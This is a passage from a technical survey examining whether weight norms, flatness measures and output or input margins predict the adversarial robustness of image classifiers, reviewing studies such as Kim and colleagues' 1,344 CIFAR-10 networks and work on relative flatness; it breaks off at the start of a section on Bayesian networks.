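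Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to robustness in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied eight choices: the architecture (a ResNet18 or one of two larger residual networks), the training method, the number of attack steps during training, the optimizer, the batch size, and whether to use data augmentation, extra images and early stopping. They used ordinary training and three forms of adversarial training. One optimizer was plain SGD, and the other also perturbs the weights during training to favour flat minima. Ordinary training has no attack steps to vary, so it accounts for only 192 of the networks.

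Kim and colleagues then attacked every network with ten steps of PGD, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8/255. They compared the measures with two outcomes. Robust accuracy is the share of test images a network still classifies correctly under attack. The robust generalization gap is its accuracy on attacked training images minus its accuracy on attacked test images.

A network can have a small gap without being robust. A network that withstands the attack on 2% of training images and 2% of test images has a gap of zero. One that withstands it on 95% of training images and 55% of test images is far more robust, but its gap is 40 points. The gaps in the experiment ranged from 0 to 70 points. Some networks withstood the attack on every training image, but none withstood it on more than about 65% of test images.

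### Weight norms and robust accuracy

The table gives rank correlations (τ) for four weight-space measures and one function-space measure. The path norm here squares the weights before multiplying them along each path. The last row shows local Lipschitzness, which Kim and colleagues estimated by searching with PGD near each training image for the largest ratio of output change to input change. For the fixed-architecture columns, they computed τ for each architecture and averaged the results.

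| Measure | Robust accuracy, all networks | Robust accuracy, architecture fixed | Gap, all networks | Gap, architecture fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path norm | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Distance from initial weights | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Local Lipschitzness | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.23 | −0.24 |

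Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.02 means that if we pick two of these networks at random, the one with the larger path norm is more robust about 51% of the time. This is barely better than chance, and the number of parameters does equally well. The network with the smaller product of spectral norms is more robust in about 57% of pairs, and the network with lower local Lipschitzness is more robust in 70%.

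This comparison somewhat favours local Lipschitzness, because measuring it and measuring robustness both involve the same kind of attack. But local Lipschitzness also depends on the scale of the scores, which probably weakens its correlation with robustness.

The norms fail partly because they are compared across different architectures. The logarithm of the product of Frobenius norms ranges from roughly 50 to 100 in the ResNet18 networks and from 140 to 200 in one of the larger architectures, so ranking both together mostly separates the architectures. Fixing the architecture removes this problem, but the correlation between the Frobenius product and robust accuracy is then 0.22, so networks with larger weights tended to be more robust.

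The near-zero correlation for the path norm also combines opposite trends. When only early stopping varied, the average τ between path norm and robust accuracy was −0.43, the direction expected if small weights favor robustness. The correlation is probably negative because prolonged adversarial training increases the norm while the network overfits to the attacked training images. When only the training method varied, the average τ was +0.36. The standard deviations are large (0.51 and 0.41), so neither trend is uniform, but whether a larger path norm goes with more or less robustness seems to depend on which training choice produced the difference.

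If we hold the training method fixed and let everything else vary, the correlation between path norm and robust accuracy averages −0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across the four methods. The path norm may therefore be slightly informative when comparing networks trained by the same method. The average correlation is −0.08 for the spectral product and −0.45 for local Lipschitzness.

### Why norms do better at predicting the gap

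Norms have a clearer relationship with the gap between training and test performance. The path norm has a correlation of 0.35 with the gap across all networks, and the Frobenius product has a correlation of 0.37 when the architecture is fixed. The positive sign agrees with the generalization bounds described earlier, which allow a larger gap when norms are larger.

The correlation is stronger if we exclude networks whose gap is close to zero simply because they fail on most attacked training images. Among networks with an average cross-entropy loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training images, τ between path norm and gap rises to 0.63.

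However, the loss on attacked training images predicts the gap even better. Across all networks, its correlation with the gap is −0.78, so networks that fitted these images more closely tended to have larger gaps. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks whose losses fell within the same band of width 0.1, the path norm's correlation with the gap was just 0.25. The path norm therefore seems to predict the gap largely because it is associated with this loss, which one can measure directly.

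Their regressions support this reading. For the networks with a loss of at most 1.5, they predicted the gap from the loss on attacked training images plus one other measure. Every combination explained 86% to 91% of the variance. Adding the path norm gave 87%, and so did adding the number of parameters, which took only three values.

They also examined more than 100 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained for robustness. The correlation between path norm and gap was 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on CIFAR-100. Among networks with the same architecture, the correlation averaged 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figure had a standard deviation of 0.26, so the relationship was unreliable there. The networks also differ in their activation functions and training data, which may affect the norms for reasons unrelated to the gap.

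### Output margins

The output margin also needs careful interpretation. Kim and colleagues converted each network's scores into values between 0 and 1, then subtracted the highest other value from the correct class's value to get the margin. They defined γ as the 10th percentile of this margin over the training images, and the inverse margin as 1/γ². On attacked images, the inverse margin has a τ of 0.61 with robust accuracy, one of the highest correlations in the study. This appears to mean that networks with smaller output margins are more robust.

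That interpretation is only partly right, because squaring γ removes its sign. Under attack, a fragile network is often confidently wrong, so its γ is near −1 and its inverse margin is near 1. A more robust network might have a γ of −0.2 and an inverse margin of 25. The inverse margin can therefore be larger for the robust network even though its margin is higher. The average margin on attacked images keeps its sign, and it has a correlation of 0.60 with robust accuracy. This positive correlation is expected, since a positive margin on an attacked image means that the attack failed.

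There is evidence that smaller output margins on unaltered images can accompany more robustness. The inverse margin correlates with robust accuracy at τ = 0.44, and the average margin correlates weakly, at −0.14. When only early stopping varied, the correlations were 0.71 and −0.56. Training for longer can therefore make a network more confident on its training images without making it more robust on new ones.

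This is possible because the scores have no fixed scale. For two classes whose scores differ by 1, softmax gives a probability margin of 0.46. Doubling all the scores raises the margin to 0.76 and lowers the inverse margin from 4.7 to 1.7 without moving the decision boundary. Ordinary training can encourage such scaling. Under adversarial training, however, some attacked images usually remain misclassified, and larger scores would increase the loss on those images, which discourages high confidence.

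The ordinary ResNet-56 in Brau and colleagues' example, which had a large output margin but a tiny radius, is an extreme case. Comparing output margins across networks requires dividing them by some measure of how quickly the scores change near the input.

Even a large margin under attack doesn't guarantee robustness on new data. The average margin on attacked training images has a rank correlation of 0.79 with the gap, so networks with larger margins there tended to lose more of their robustness on test images. The most robust networks had an average loss between 0.5 and 1.0 on attacked training images, rather than the lowest possible loss. Kim and colleagues conclude that increasing the margin beyond a certain point may harm robust generalization. The correlation can't establish that larger margins cause the harm, but the pattern is what we would expect from overfitting.

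### Input margins

The exact input margin at a training image is the robustness radius there, so the open question is whether it predicts behaviour on other images. Kim and colleagues did not include this distance in their comparison. The closest measure they tested is boundary thickness. To compute it, they used an ℓ2 PGD attack to find a nearby point that the network classifies differently, then measured the length of the part of the line between the two points where the original class's probability exceeds the new class's by 0 to 0.75.

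Boundary thickness has a τ of 0.32 with robust accuracy, and 0.62 when only early stopping varies. Its correlation with the gap is −0.02 across all networks, but it is strong among networks trained with the basic form of adversarial training. The original study of boundary thickness compared only networks of that kind, so its finding was correct for them but did not extend to other training methods.

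*Input margins can predict generalization too* examines whether input margins predict ordinary test accuracy, using a public benchmark of 550 image classifiers divided into eight tasks. For each network, the researchers averaged the approximate input margin, which is the distance from an image to the decision boundary, over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. On most tasks, this average did not predict which networks generalized better. It became a good predictor when they measured the distance only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most.

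The likely explanation is that the nearest boundary often lies in a direction in which real images hardly vary. The border pixels of MNIST images, for example, are always black, but an attacker may change a network's decision by brightening them. Distances to the boundary in such directions matter for adversarial robustness, though not for ordinary test accuracy. The restricted margin therefore suits the benchmark's purpose, but it can greatly overstate the robustness radius, since an attacker can use any direction. Melamed and colleagues likewise found that networks can be sensitive in directions outside the data subspace.

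### Flatness and the more robust networks

A correlation across all 1,344 networks may mainly reflect the difference between networks with almost no robustness and the rest. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated their regressions to predict robust accuracy from the loss on attacked training images and one other measure at a time. The results were much weaker than for the gap, and function-space measures lost most of their advantage.

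| Measure added to the regression | Variance in robust accuracy explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Path norm | 0.07 |
| Product of spectral norms | 0.14 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.14 |
| Local Lipschitzness | 0.16 |
| Average output margin, attacked images | 0.24 |
| Sharpness | 0.33 |
| Scale-invariant sharpness | 0.41 |
| Tolerance to weight noise, unaltered images | 0.40 |
| Tolerance to weight noise, attacked images | 0.48 |

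No measure explains half of the variance, and local Lipschitzness does barely better than the products of norms. Measures of flatness, which are weight-space measures, perform best. This is the study's strongest evidence that some measures computed from the weights are informative about robustness.

The measure with the highest R² is the reciprocal of the largest amount of random weight noise that raises the network's error by less than 10 percentage points. When error is measured on attacked images, this reciprocal has a τ of 0.61 with robust accuracy across all networks. Part of this correlation arises almost automatically. If a network already misclassifies nearly every attacked image, noise can hardly increase its error, so it tolerates a lot of noise and its reciprocal is very small. Kim and colleagues found values below 5 for non-robust networks and above 5 for robust ones. This effect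 can't account for much of the R² of 0.48 if the regression leaves out networks with high loss on attacked images, as their regressions for the gap did.

Whether flatter networks are more robust also depends on how flatness is measured. Sharpness here is the increase in loss after a small change to the weights chosen to raise the loss. Across all networks, its scale-invariant version has a τ of 0.33 with robust accuracy, so sharper networks tended to be more robust. Another measure averages the increase in attacked loss over random weight changes. Its correlation with robust accuracy is −0.42, so by this measure flatter networks tended to be more robust, but it explained only 12% of the variance in the regression.

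R² describes how well a linear equation fits, so a measure with a curved relationship to robustness can score poorly even if it ranks networks well. The path norm, for example, has a nearly linear relationship with the gap only after a log transform. The table shows that these measures are poor linear predictors, but transformed or combined measures might predict better.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

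Ten steps of PGD is a fairly weak attack. A stronger one would find more errors, and the increase might depend on how a network was trained. Kim and colleagues estimated that AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks, would have taken at least a year on their six graphics processors. They ran it on 30 RobustBench networks and found that the gaps under the two attacks were almost linearly related, with two exceptions. This supports using PGD to measure the gap in published networks, but it is weaker support for the robust accuracies in the full experiment, where many networks were trained against a one-step attack. Such training can make a network overfit severely to that attack.

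The mixture of training methods also influences the correlations. Adversarial training can change robustness far more than it changes the norm, so including both ordinary and adversarial training makes robustness harder to predict from norms. But a norm that predicts robustness only when the training method and architecture are fixed isn't a general measure of it. The experiment also uses a single dataset for most comparisons and tests only one attack distance. Two networks with typical radii of 1/255 and 6/255 could both have low robust accuracy at 8/255, even though their radii differ sixfold.

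The results are therefore good evidence that weight norms do not rank varied CIFAR-10 networks by robustness, and weaker evidence about networks that differ in only a few ways. Local Lipschitzness, with a correlation of −0.40, still puts three in ten pairs of networks in the wrong order, so the results don't show that measuring it solves the problem.

### Layer norms after adversarial training

A more direct test compares the norms of networks known to be robust with those of networks known to be fragile. In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and Huang (2021) trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, using ordinary training and three forms of adversarial training. They computed each layer's ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the largest absolute coordinate of a vector. In a convolutional layer, it equals the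 largest sum of absolute weights in any one filter. For ℓ∞ attacks, this norm is the counterpart of the spectral norm.

The adversarially trained networks were much more robust than the ordinary networks under AutoAttack at 8/255, but their layer norms were similar or larger. The increase in norms was especially clear in ResNet-18 and SENet-18. Small layer norms are therefore not necessary for this kind of robustness. The theoretical guarantee requires dividing the norms by the output margins. This comparison does not do that, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee.

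Liang and Huang also tested whether reducing the norms improves robustness. They trained networks with weight decay, with a cap on the layers' singular values, and with two versions of a penalty on the layer norms, each at four strengths. All of these networks had almost no robust accuracy at ℓ∞ distances of 4/255 and 8/255, so the table shows accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Architecture | No norm regularization | Strongest setting of each method | Best of the 16 settings |
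|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 48.8 to 56.9 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 20.0 to 35.2 | 43.2 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 to 33.6 | 38.2 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 23.2 to 29.2 | 34.3 |

The strongest setting of every method reduced robust accuracy in every architecture. Milder settings sometimes improved it, most clearly in ResNet-18, where capping the singular values at 1.5 raised it from 37.0% to 43.2%. Because this is the best of 16 settings, some of the improvement may be luck. The results are evidence against a general claim that smaller layer norms make networks more robust, but moderate regularization may still help.

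Liang and Huang observed that the norms of the batch normalization layers sometimes grew enormously when they penalized the other layers. These larger norms appeared to compensate for the smaller weights elsewhere. If so, the penalty reduced the reported convolutional norms without reducing the network's sensitivity by the same factor, which weakens the experiment as a test of Lipschitz constants.

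They support the experiments with two theoretical results. The first is that the layer norms can be arbitrarily large while the Lipschitz constant is zero, which is an extreme case of the misalignment between layers described earlier. For example, a layer diag(1000, 0) followed by diag(0, 1000) always outputs zero, because the second layer uses only the coordinate that the first sets to zero.

The second result assumes that inputs from different classes are always more than 2ε apart. For any number ξ, however large, some neural network then classifies every input correctly throughout its ε-ball but has a global Lipschitz constant of at least ξ. The ε-balls of different classes don't overlap, so a continuous function can label them all correctly, and a sufficiently large network can approximate that function. To make the Lipschitz constant large, the proof adds two regions far from the data.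 The network's outputs on the two regions must differ by at least 1, but the regions can be arbitrarily close together. Halving the distance between them doubles the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant without affecting the decisions near the data.

The earlier classifier that is steep only for inputs above 1,000 is an example of this. The theorem doesn't show that trained networks have their steepest regions in such harmless places. In the toy problem that Khromov and Singh examined, the steepest regions were near the decision boundary and close to the training data. The theorem also doesn't specify how large the network must be or whether training would find it.

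Liang and Huang also attacked an earlier network with orthogonal convolutional layers and found a robust accuracy of 8.4% at an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, compared with 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks at the time. The network's layers limit ℓ2 changes, and an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74 in a CIFAR-10 image, about twelve times the distance of 36/255 at which researchers usually certify such networks. The result shows that constraining the layers' norms gives little protection against this larger attack, but it doesn't refute the certificates at smaller distances.

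### Networks that differ only in their random seed

All these comparisons change the training procedure, so differences in robustness could come from many sources. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, changing only the random seed. They stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. For 100 test images per network, they ran a verifier, which tries to prove that no input within a given ℓ∞ distance of the image changes the network's decision.

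| Distance ε | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation of test accuracy was only 0.057 points, while that of certified robustness at ε = 0.007 was about 500 times as large. The ratio somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because stopping training at a fixed accuracy forces the networks to have similar accuracies. Even so, certified robustness varied far more than the choice of 100 images would normally cause.

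Le and Cao split the 100 images in half to check whether the differences persisted on other images. The networks' results on the two halves correlated at 0.966 or higher at every distance. The seeds therefore produced networks that consistently differed in how many images the verifier could certify.

A second experiment gave less clear results. Le and Cao trained ten networks to recognise frost in images of the surface of Mars, stopping at 84% accuracy. Certified robustness had a standard deviation of 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the distance, and the correlation between the two halves fell as low as 0.311. If ten equally robust networks each had a 60% chance of certification on every image, independently of the others, 100 images would give a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. Some of the smaller differences on this dataset could therefore be due to chance.

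Certified robustness can also understate the true share of robust decisions, because the verifier had only five minutes per image and the reported percentages don't separate images with a proven counterexample from those on which it ran out of time. On MNIST, the mean fell from 81.6% to 22.3% as ε rose from 0.006 to 0.008. Perhaps most radii lie in that narrow range, but the verifier may also have started to run out of time as the permitted region grew. Some seeds may therefore have produced networks that were harder to verify rather than less robust.

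Le and Cao compare these standard deviations with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 percentage points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. The comparison is a good reason to repeat such experiments with several seeds, but it doesn't establish that the published improvements are noise. Many of those networks were trained specifically for certification, and their results may vary much less between seeds.

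Le and Cao did not report weight norms, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a norm would have predicted which seeds produced more robust networks. The experiment does show that the training recipe and test accuracy do not determine certified robustness. Networks trained with the same recipe may well have similar norms, in which case the norms would explain little of the variation in robustness, but we would need to measure them to know.

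## Whether a flat loss in weight space means robustness to input changes

In Kim and colleagues' regressions, flatness predicted robust accuracy better than weight norms did. Flatness measures are based on the hypothesis that if small changes to a network's weights hardly raise its loss, small changes to its input won't raise it much either. A good argument for this is that a layer multiplies its weights W by its input z, so changing either one can produce the same change in Wz.

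### Turning an input change into a weight change

Suppose a layer receives the vector z and an attacker adds δ to it. Then

W(z + δ) = (W + ΔW)z, with ΔW = Wδzᵀ/‖z‖²,

because zᵀz = ‖z‖². The Frobenius norm of ΔW is ‖Wδ‖/‖z‖, which is at most ‖W‖₂‖δ‖/‖z‖. If the decision survives every weight change smaller than ρ, it therefore survives every input change smaller than ρ‖z‖/‖W‖₂.

The linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = 0 gives the input x = (1, 1) a score of 7. The smallest weight change that brings this score to 0 moves w to (−0.5, 0.5) and has length 7/√2 ≈ 4.95. Multiplying that length by ‖x‖/‖w‖ = √2/5 gives 1.4, which is the exact robustness radius. This conversion factor matters because doubling w doubles the tolerance to weight changes but leaves the radius at 1.4.

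In a deep network, the identity still holds for the first layer because the later layers receive the same vector either way. However, it no longer connects robustness to flatness as researchers usually measure it. Flatness normally describes the average loss over a training set when all inputs share one weight change, whereas ΔW is tailored to a single input. If a weight change raises the loss by 5 on one of 50,000 training images and does not affect the others, the average rises by only 0.0001. Measures based on the Hessian also describe only very small weight changes, and a larger change may switch on a ReLU. In the small ReLU network from earlier, both units are off at (−1, −1), so the output there is flat in the first layer's weights, but the decision still changes at a distance of 1.88.

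For a later layer, z is a non-linear function φ of the network's input x, and the attacker controls x. If the earlier layers can stretch distances by up to a factor of 100, a tolerance of 1 in z guarantees a tolerance of only 0.01 in x. Converting a tolerance in z to one in x therefore requires a Lipschitz constant for φ, which is hard to bound tightly.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, give the best version of the argument for the first layer. Let g be the gradient of a single-output network f with respect to W₁x. The gradient with respect to the first layer's weights is gxᵀ, and the gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀg, so

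‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖₂/‖x‖) × ‖∇_W₁ f‖.

If the network fits every training target exactly under squared loss (with the usual factor of ½), the trace of the Hessian equals the average of ‖∇_W f‖² over the training set. A flat minimum therefore limits the average squared input gradient at the training inputs, if ‖W₁‖₂ is not too large and no input has too small a norm. Rescaling the layers can loosen this limit, but the limit still holds. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves a similar bound for a version of flatness that removes such rescaling symmetries.

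Ma and Ying's inequality gives only an upper limit on the length of the input gradient, so equally flat networks can differ in robustness. The two linear networks with identical layer norms also have the same Hessian trace, but their robustness radii at the input (0.25, 1) are 0.31 and 0.88. The inequality gives a limit of 4.35 for both, while the actual gradient lengths are 4.01 and 1.41.

In trained networks, the gradients with respect to weights and inputs may be more closely related than the inequality requires. Ma and Ying compared them in a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and in a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. The two gradients were strongly correlated across solutions that SGD found with different learning rates and batch sizes. This is evidence that flatness can be informative when only the learning rate and batch size vary, but it concerns only average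 gradients at the training inputs.

### Relative flatness and its bound on the loss

Most classifiers are trained on cross-entropy rather than squared loss, so their flatness also depends on how confident they are. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) works out this dependence for relative flatness, a measure that *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) introduced to avoid the rescaling problem. Walter and colleagues use a simplified version, which multiplies the Hessian trace for one layer by the squared norm of that layer's weights. They call it relative sharpness because large values mean a sharp loss.

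They apply it to the matrix W that turns the features φ(x) of the last hidden layer into class scores. If pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j, relative sharpness at an input is

κ = ‖W‖_F² × ‖φ(x)‖² × Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

Multiplying W by 10 and dividing the features by 10 leaves κ unchanged. The sum is largest when the network gives every class the same probability and approaches zero when it gives one class nearly all of the probability.

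To bound the loss at a nearby input, Walter and colleagues rewrite the change in the features as a change in W and expand the loss in powers of that change. They assume that inputs have length at most 1, that φ has Lipschitz constant L, and that the feature vector has length at least r. For a network with k classes and m features at a minimum of the loss, they state that an input change of length δ raises the loss by at most

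δ²L²κ/(2r²) + δ³kmL⁶/(24r³).

A smaller κ permits a larger δ for the same increase in loss, but the second term doesn't contain κ. Even with κ = 0, the guaranteed distance for a loss increase of ε is only (r/L²) × (24ε/(km))^(1/3). With ten classes, 512 features, r = L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this distance is 0.078. Raising L to 10 reduces it to 0.00078. In this sense, Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness gives local but not global robustness. They don't intend the bound as a practical certificate. The bound also limits the loss rather than the decision, although a correct decision can't change while the loss stays below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because the correct class then has more than half of the probability.

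However, the bound omits the slope of the loss, as Opazo (2026) points out in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*. At a minimum of the average training loss, the slopes for individual examples cancel out but need not be zero. In Opazo's counterexample, which one can check by hand, three training examples all have the input 1, but two belong to class 1 and one to class 0. The best fit gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. Changing the input from 1 to 0.99 then raises the loss on a class-1 example by 0.00232, more than 210 times what the bound allows. The bound therefore can't be correct as stated for a whole training set.

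The missing slope also matters in trained networks. Opazo took five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and moved the features of 2,048 test images by 0.1% of their length in the most harmful direction. In every case the loss rose by more than the κ term alone, and the omitted slope term was typically about ten times as large. A corrected bound for a feature change d is

loss increase ≤ ‖g‖‖d‖ + D²‖d‖²/8,

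where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between two rows of W. This bound holds for changes of any size, but one has to compute g at each input, and turning the result into an input distance still requires a Lipschitz constant for φ.

Opazo also shows that κ can differ between networks that compute the same probabilities. Adding the same vector to every row of W adds the same amount to every class's score, so the softmax probabilities don't change. But it changes ‖W‖_F, so κ can become arbitrarily large. D stays the same because it depends only on differences between rows.

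### Making a network flatter without moving its boundary

To test their theory, Walter and colleagues multiplied W by a factor s after training, using four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their main case was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A larger s makes the network more confident and therefore flatter. They generated weak ℓ2 attacks of length up to 0.025, under which the original network kept 90.33% accuracy. They measured the loss at each of the 25 steps for values of s from 0.25 to 50.

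As s grew, the increase in loss along these paths shrank towards zero for most images. In an example with s = 50, the loss stayed almost constant over many steps and then rose sharply. Walter and colleagues call the flat stretch a basin and treat its width as the distance within which flatness makes the network robust to changes in the input.

Their formulation has no bias in the last layer, so multiplying W by s multiplies every score by s and leaves every robustness radius unchanged. With two classes and an output margin of 0.2 before scaling, the loss falls from 0.60 at s = 1 to 0.00005 at s = 50. Just past the boundary, where the margin before scaling is −0.2, the loss rises from 0.80 to 10. Scaling flattens the loss on the correct side of the boundary and steepens it on the wrong side, but does not move the boundary. This experiment supports the claim about changes in loss, but the flatter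 networks are no more robust under the definition of local robustness used here.

Walter and colleagues also used a stronger attack on the ResNet-18, ten steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. Measured robust accuracy rose from 0% at s = 1 to 93% at s = 100, the network's accuracy on unaltered images. This rise was misleading, because the adversarial examples found at s = 1 fooled all the scaled networks too. The attack failed on the scaled networks because the gradients were too small to guide it, a problem known as gradient masking. If scaling raises an output margin from 10 to 1,000, the probability of the other classes is around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero.

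The comparison between images is better evidence for a link between flatness and robustness. With s fixed at 1, images with lower relative sharpness tended to have wider basins, though the trend was less clear on CIFAR-100. But ‖W‖_F is the same for every image, so all the variation in κ comes from the network's confidence and the length of the feature vector. Both depend on the image, so the result doesn't show that a single measure of the whole network predicts its robustness.

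Walter and colleagues found that the more robust of two ResNets was slightly sharper, as measured by the Hessian trace. The adversarially trained network had basins roughly 20 times as wide as those of the ordinary one, but its trace was about 1.0, compared with 0.6. It was sharper by this measure because it was less confident.

### Flat regions where the network is confidently wrong

The formula for κ doesn't contain the correct label, so for two classes the confidence term is the same whether the network is nearly certain of the right class or of the wrong one.

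| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy loss | Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.002 |

An attack that starts at a confidently classified image passes through the rows of this table from top to bottom. Sharpness peaks near the decision boundary, then falls as the network becomes confident in the wrong class.

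Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, found this pattern by continuing attacks after the network's prediction had changed. They trained the same four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ran ten steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, and computed relative sharpness at the altered image after every step. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until about the third step and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising until it levelled off. They called these flat regions of wrong predictions uncanny valleys. On CIFAR-100, the unaltered images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attacks still ended in flat ones.

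Adversarial training moved these flat regions further away. The attack needed more steps to get past the sharp region in networks trained against larger perturbations. With an attack distance of 12/255, it stayed in the sharp region for all 20 steps on networks trained at more than 5/255. A stronger attack, with 50 steps and a distance of 24/255, reached flat regions in more of the networks.

An adversarial example in such a region may be locally robust, since the network can give the same wrong answer for every input around it. The valleys are therefore compatible with the claim that a flat loss goes with a stable decision nearby, but they show that flatness at an input does not indicate a correct prediction. They are also a reason to check confidence when comparing networks by flatness, because training can lower κ by raising confidence without moving the decision boundary.

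### Flatness of the adversarial loss

Some of the strongest evidence that flatness accompanies robustness concerns a different loss. The ordinary loss at an image is the loss on the unaltered image. The adversarial loss is the largest loss an attacker can cause within the permitted distance:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y).

A network can classify every unaltered image confidently and still misclassify every attacked one, so its ordinary loss may be low and flat even though its adversarial loss is high. Measuring the flatness of the adversarial loss means changing the weights and then searching for adversarial inputs again, so the measure already includes information about how the network behaves near each input.

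Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured this kind of flatness in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with many forms of adversarial training. They added random changes of up to half of each layer's weight norm, attacked the changed network with PGD at an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, and recorded the average increase in adversarial loss on test images. Scaling the changes to each layer's norm makes the measure insensitive to rescaling between layers. The increase had a correlation of 0.85 with adversarial test loss and a Spearman rank correlation of 0.87, so flatter networks tended to have lower adversarial loss. When the weight changes were chosen to raise the adversarial loss the most, the correlation was only 0.54.

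The next table shows some of their networks. AT-AWP also perturbs the weights during adversarial training to favour a flat adversarial loss. Entropy-SGD is an optimizer that seeks flat minima, and SiLU is a smooth alternative to ReLU. Robust error is the percentage of test images that the network misclassifies under AutoAttack. The loss increases are for the fully trained networks.

| Training | Increase in adversarial loss | Robust error, full training | Robust error, early stopping |
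|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| AT-AWP | 0.35 | 54.3 | 53.6 |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 58.6 | 56.9 |
| SiLU activation | 1.71 | 60.0 | 53.7 |
| Basic adversarial training | 1.21 | 62.8 | 54.6 |

Much of the relationship between flatness and robustness seems to reflect robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images declines late in training while robustness on training images keeps improving. Stutz and colleagues found that the adversarial loss became sharper during robust overfitting and that early stopping produced flatter networks. With early stopping, AT-AWP is only one point better than basic adversarial training, and Entropy-SGD is 2.3 points worse. Seeking a flat minimum therefore helps prevent overfitting but does not reliably add robustness beyond what early stopping achieves.

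The correlations are also with adversarial loss rather than robust error. Larger scores on images that the network gets wrong increase the adversarial loss and probably also its sensitivity to weight changes. Differences in score scale could therefore explain some of the correlation. Stutz and colleagues say that flatness of the ordinary loss can't be expected to correlate with robustness. They found no correlation between robustness and the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Rescaling one network's weights changed that eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936.

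Measuring the flatness of the adversarial loss takes more computation than testing robustness. It requires a new attack for every weight change, while measuring the adversarial loss itself requires attacking the original network once. Flatness is more useful for explaining robust overfitting than for avoiding the search for adversarial examples around each input.

### How the scale of the scores reverses a correlation

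*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows how strongly the scale of a network's scores can affect conclusions about flatness. The paper studies error on ordinary test images and on images from changed distributions, such as sketches, rather than adversarial attacks. Its main measure, adaptive sharpness, is the largest increase in loss when each weight may change in proportion to its size. Rescaling the weights without changing the function does not affect adaptive sharpness, which answers the objection by Dinh and colleagues. However, once a network classifies all its training images correctly, multiplying its scores by a large factor still pushes both the loss and the sharpness towards zero.

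To remove this effect, they divided each image's scores by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss. They then trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, data augmentation and use of sharpness-aware training, and kept those with at most 1% training error. For the ResNets, the rank correlation (τ) between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with normalized scores and −0.36 without, so flatter networks in the same set appeared to generalize better or worse depending on whether the scores were normalized. For the vision transformers, τ was −0.68 without normalization.

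A likely reason is that strong augmentation and mixup (training on blends of images) make networks less confident. Such networks look sharper when the scores are not normalized, even if they make fewer errors. Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharper networks tended to have higher test error, but this did not hold between groups with different settings. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) also reports that regularization often leads to sharper minima, which can coincide with better robustness.

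The same difficulty applies to local robustness, as the scaled ResNets showed. Normalizing the scores removes the effect of scale, but even then sharpness does not reliably predict ordinary test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues found vision transformers with the same test error whose sharpness differed by a factor of ten. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, even on a task where the error ranged from 45% to 95%.

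## Whether averaging over a weight posterior makes a network robust

Flatness describes how one network responds when its weights change. A Bayesian neural network makes each prediction by averaging the class probabilities from many weight settings. If the individual networks are fragile in different input directions, the average might be more robust than any of them. Several research groups have described Bayesian neural networks as inherently robust.

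Weight-space measures are even harder to interpret for a Bayesian neural network than for an ordinary one. The prior, and usually the approximate posterior, are defined over weights, but robustness depends on the distribution over functions that they imply, and the final decision depends on the average of those functions.

### From weights to functions

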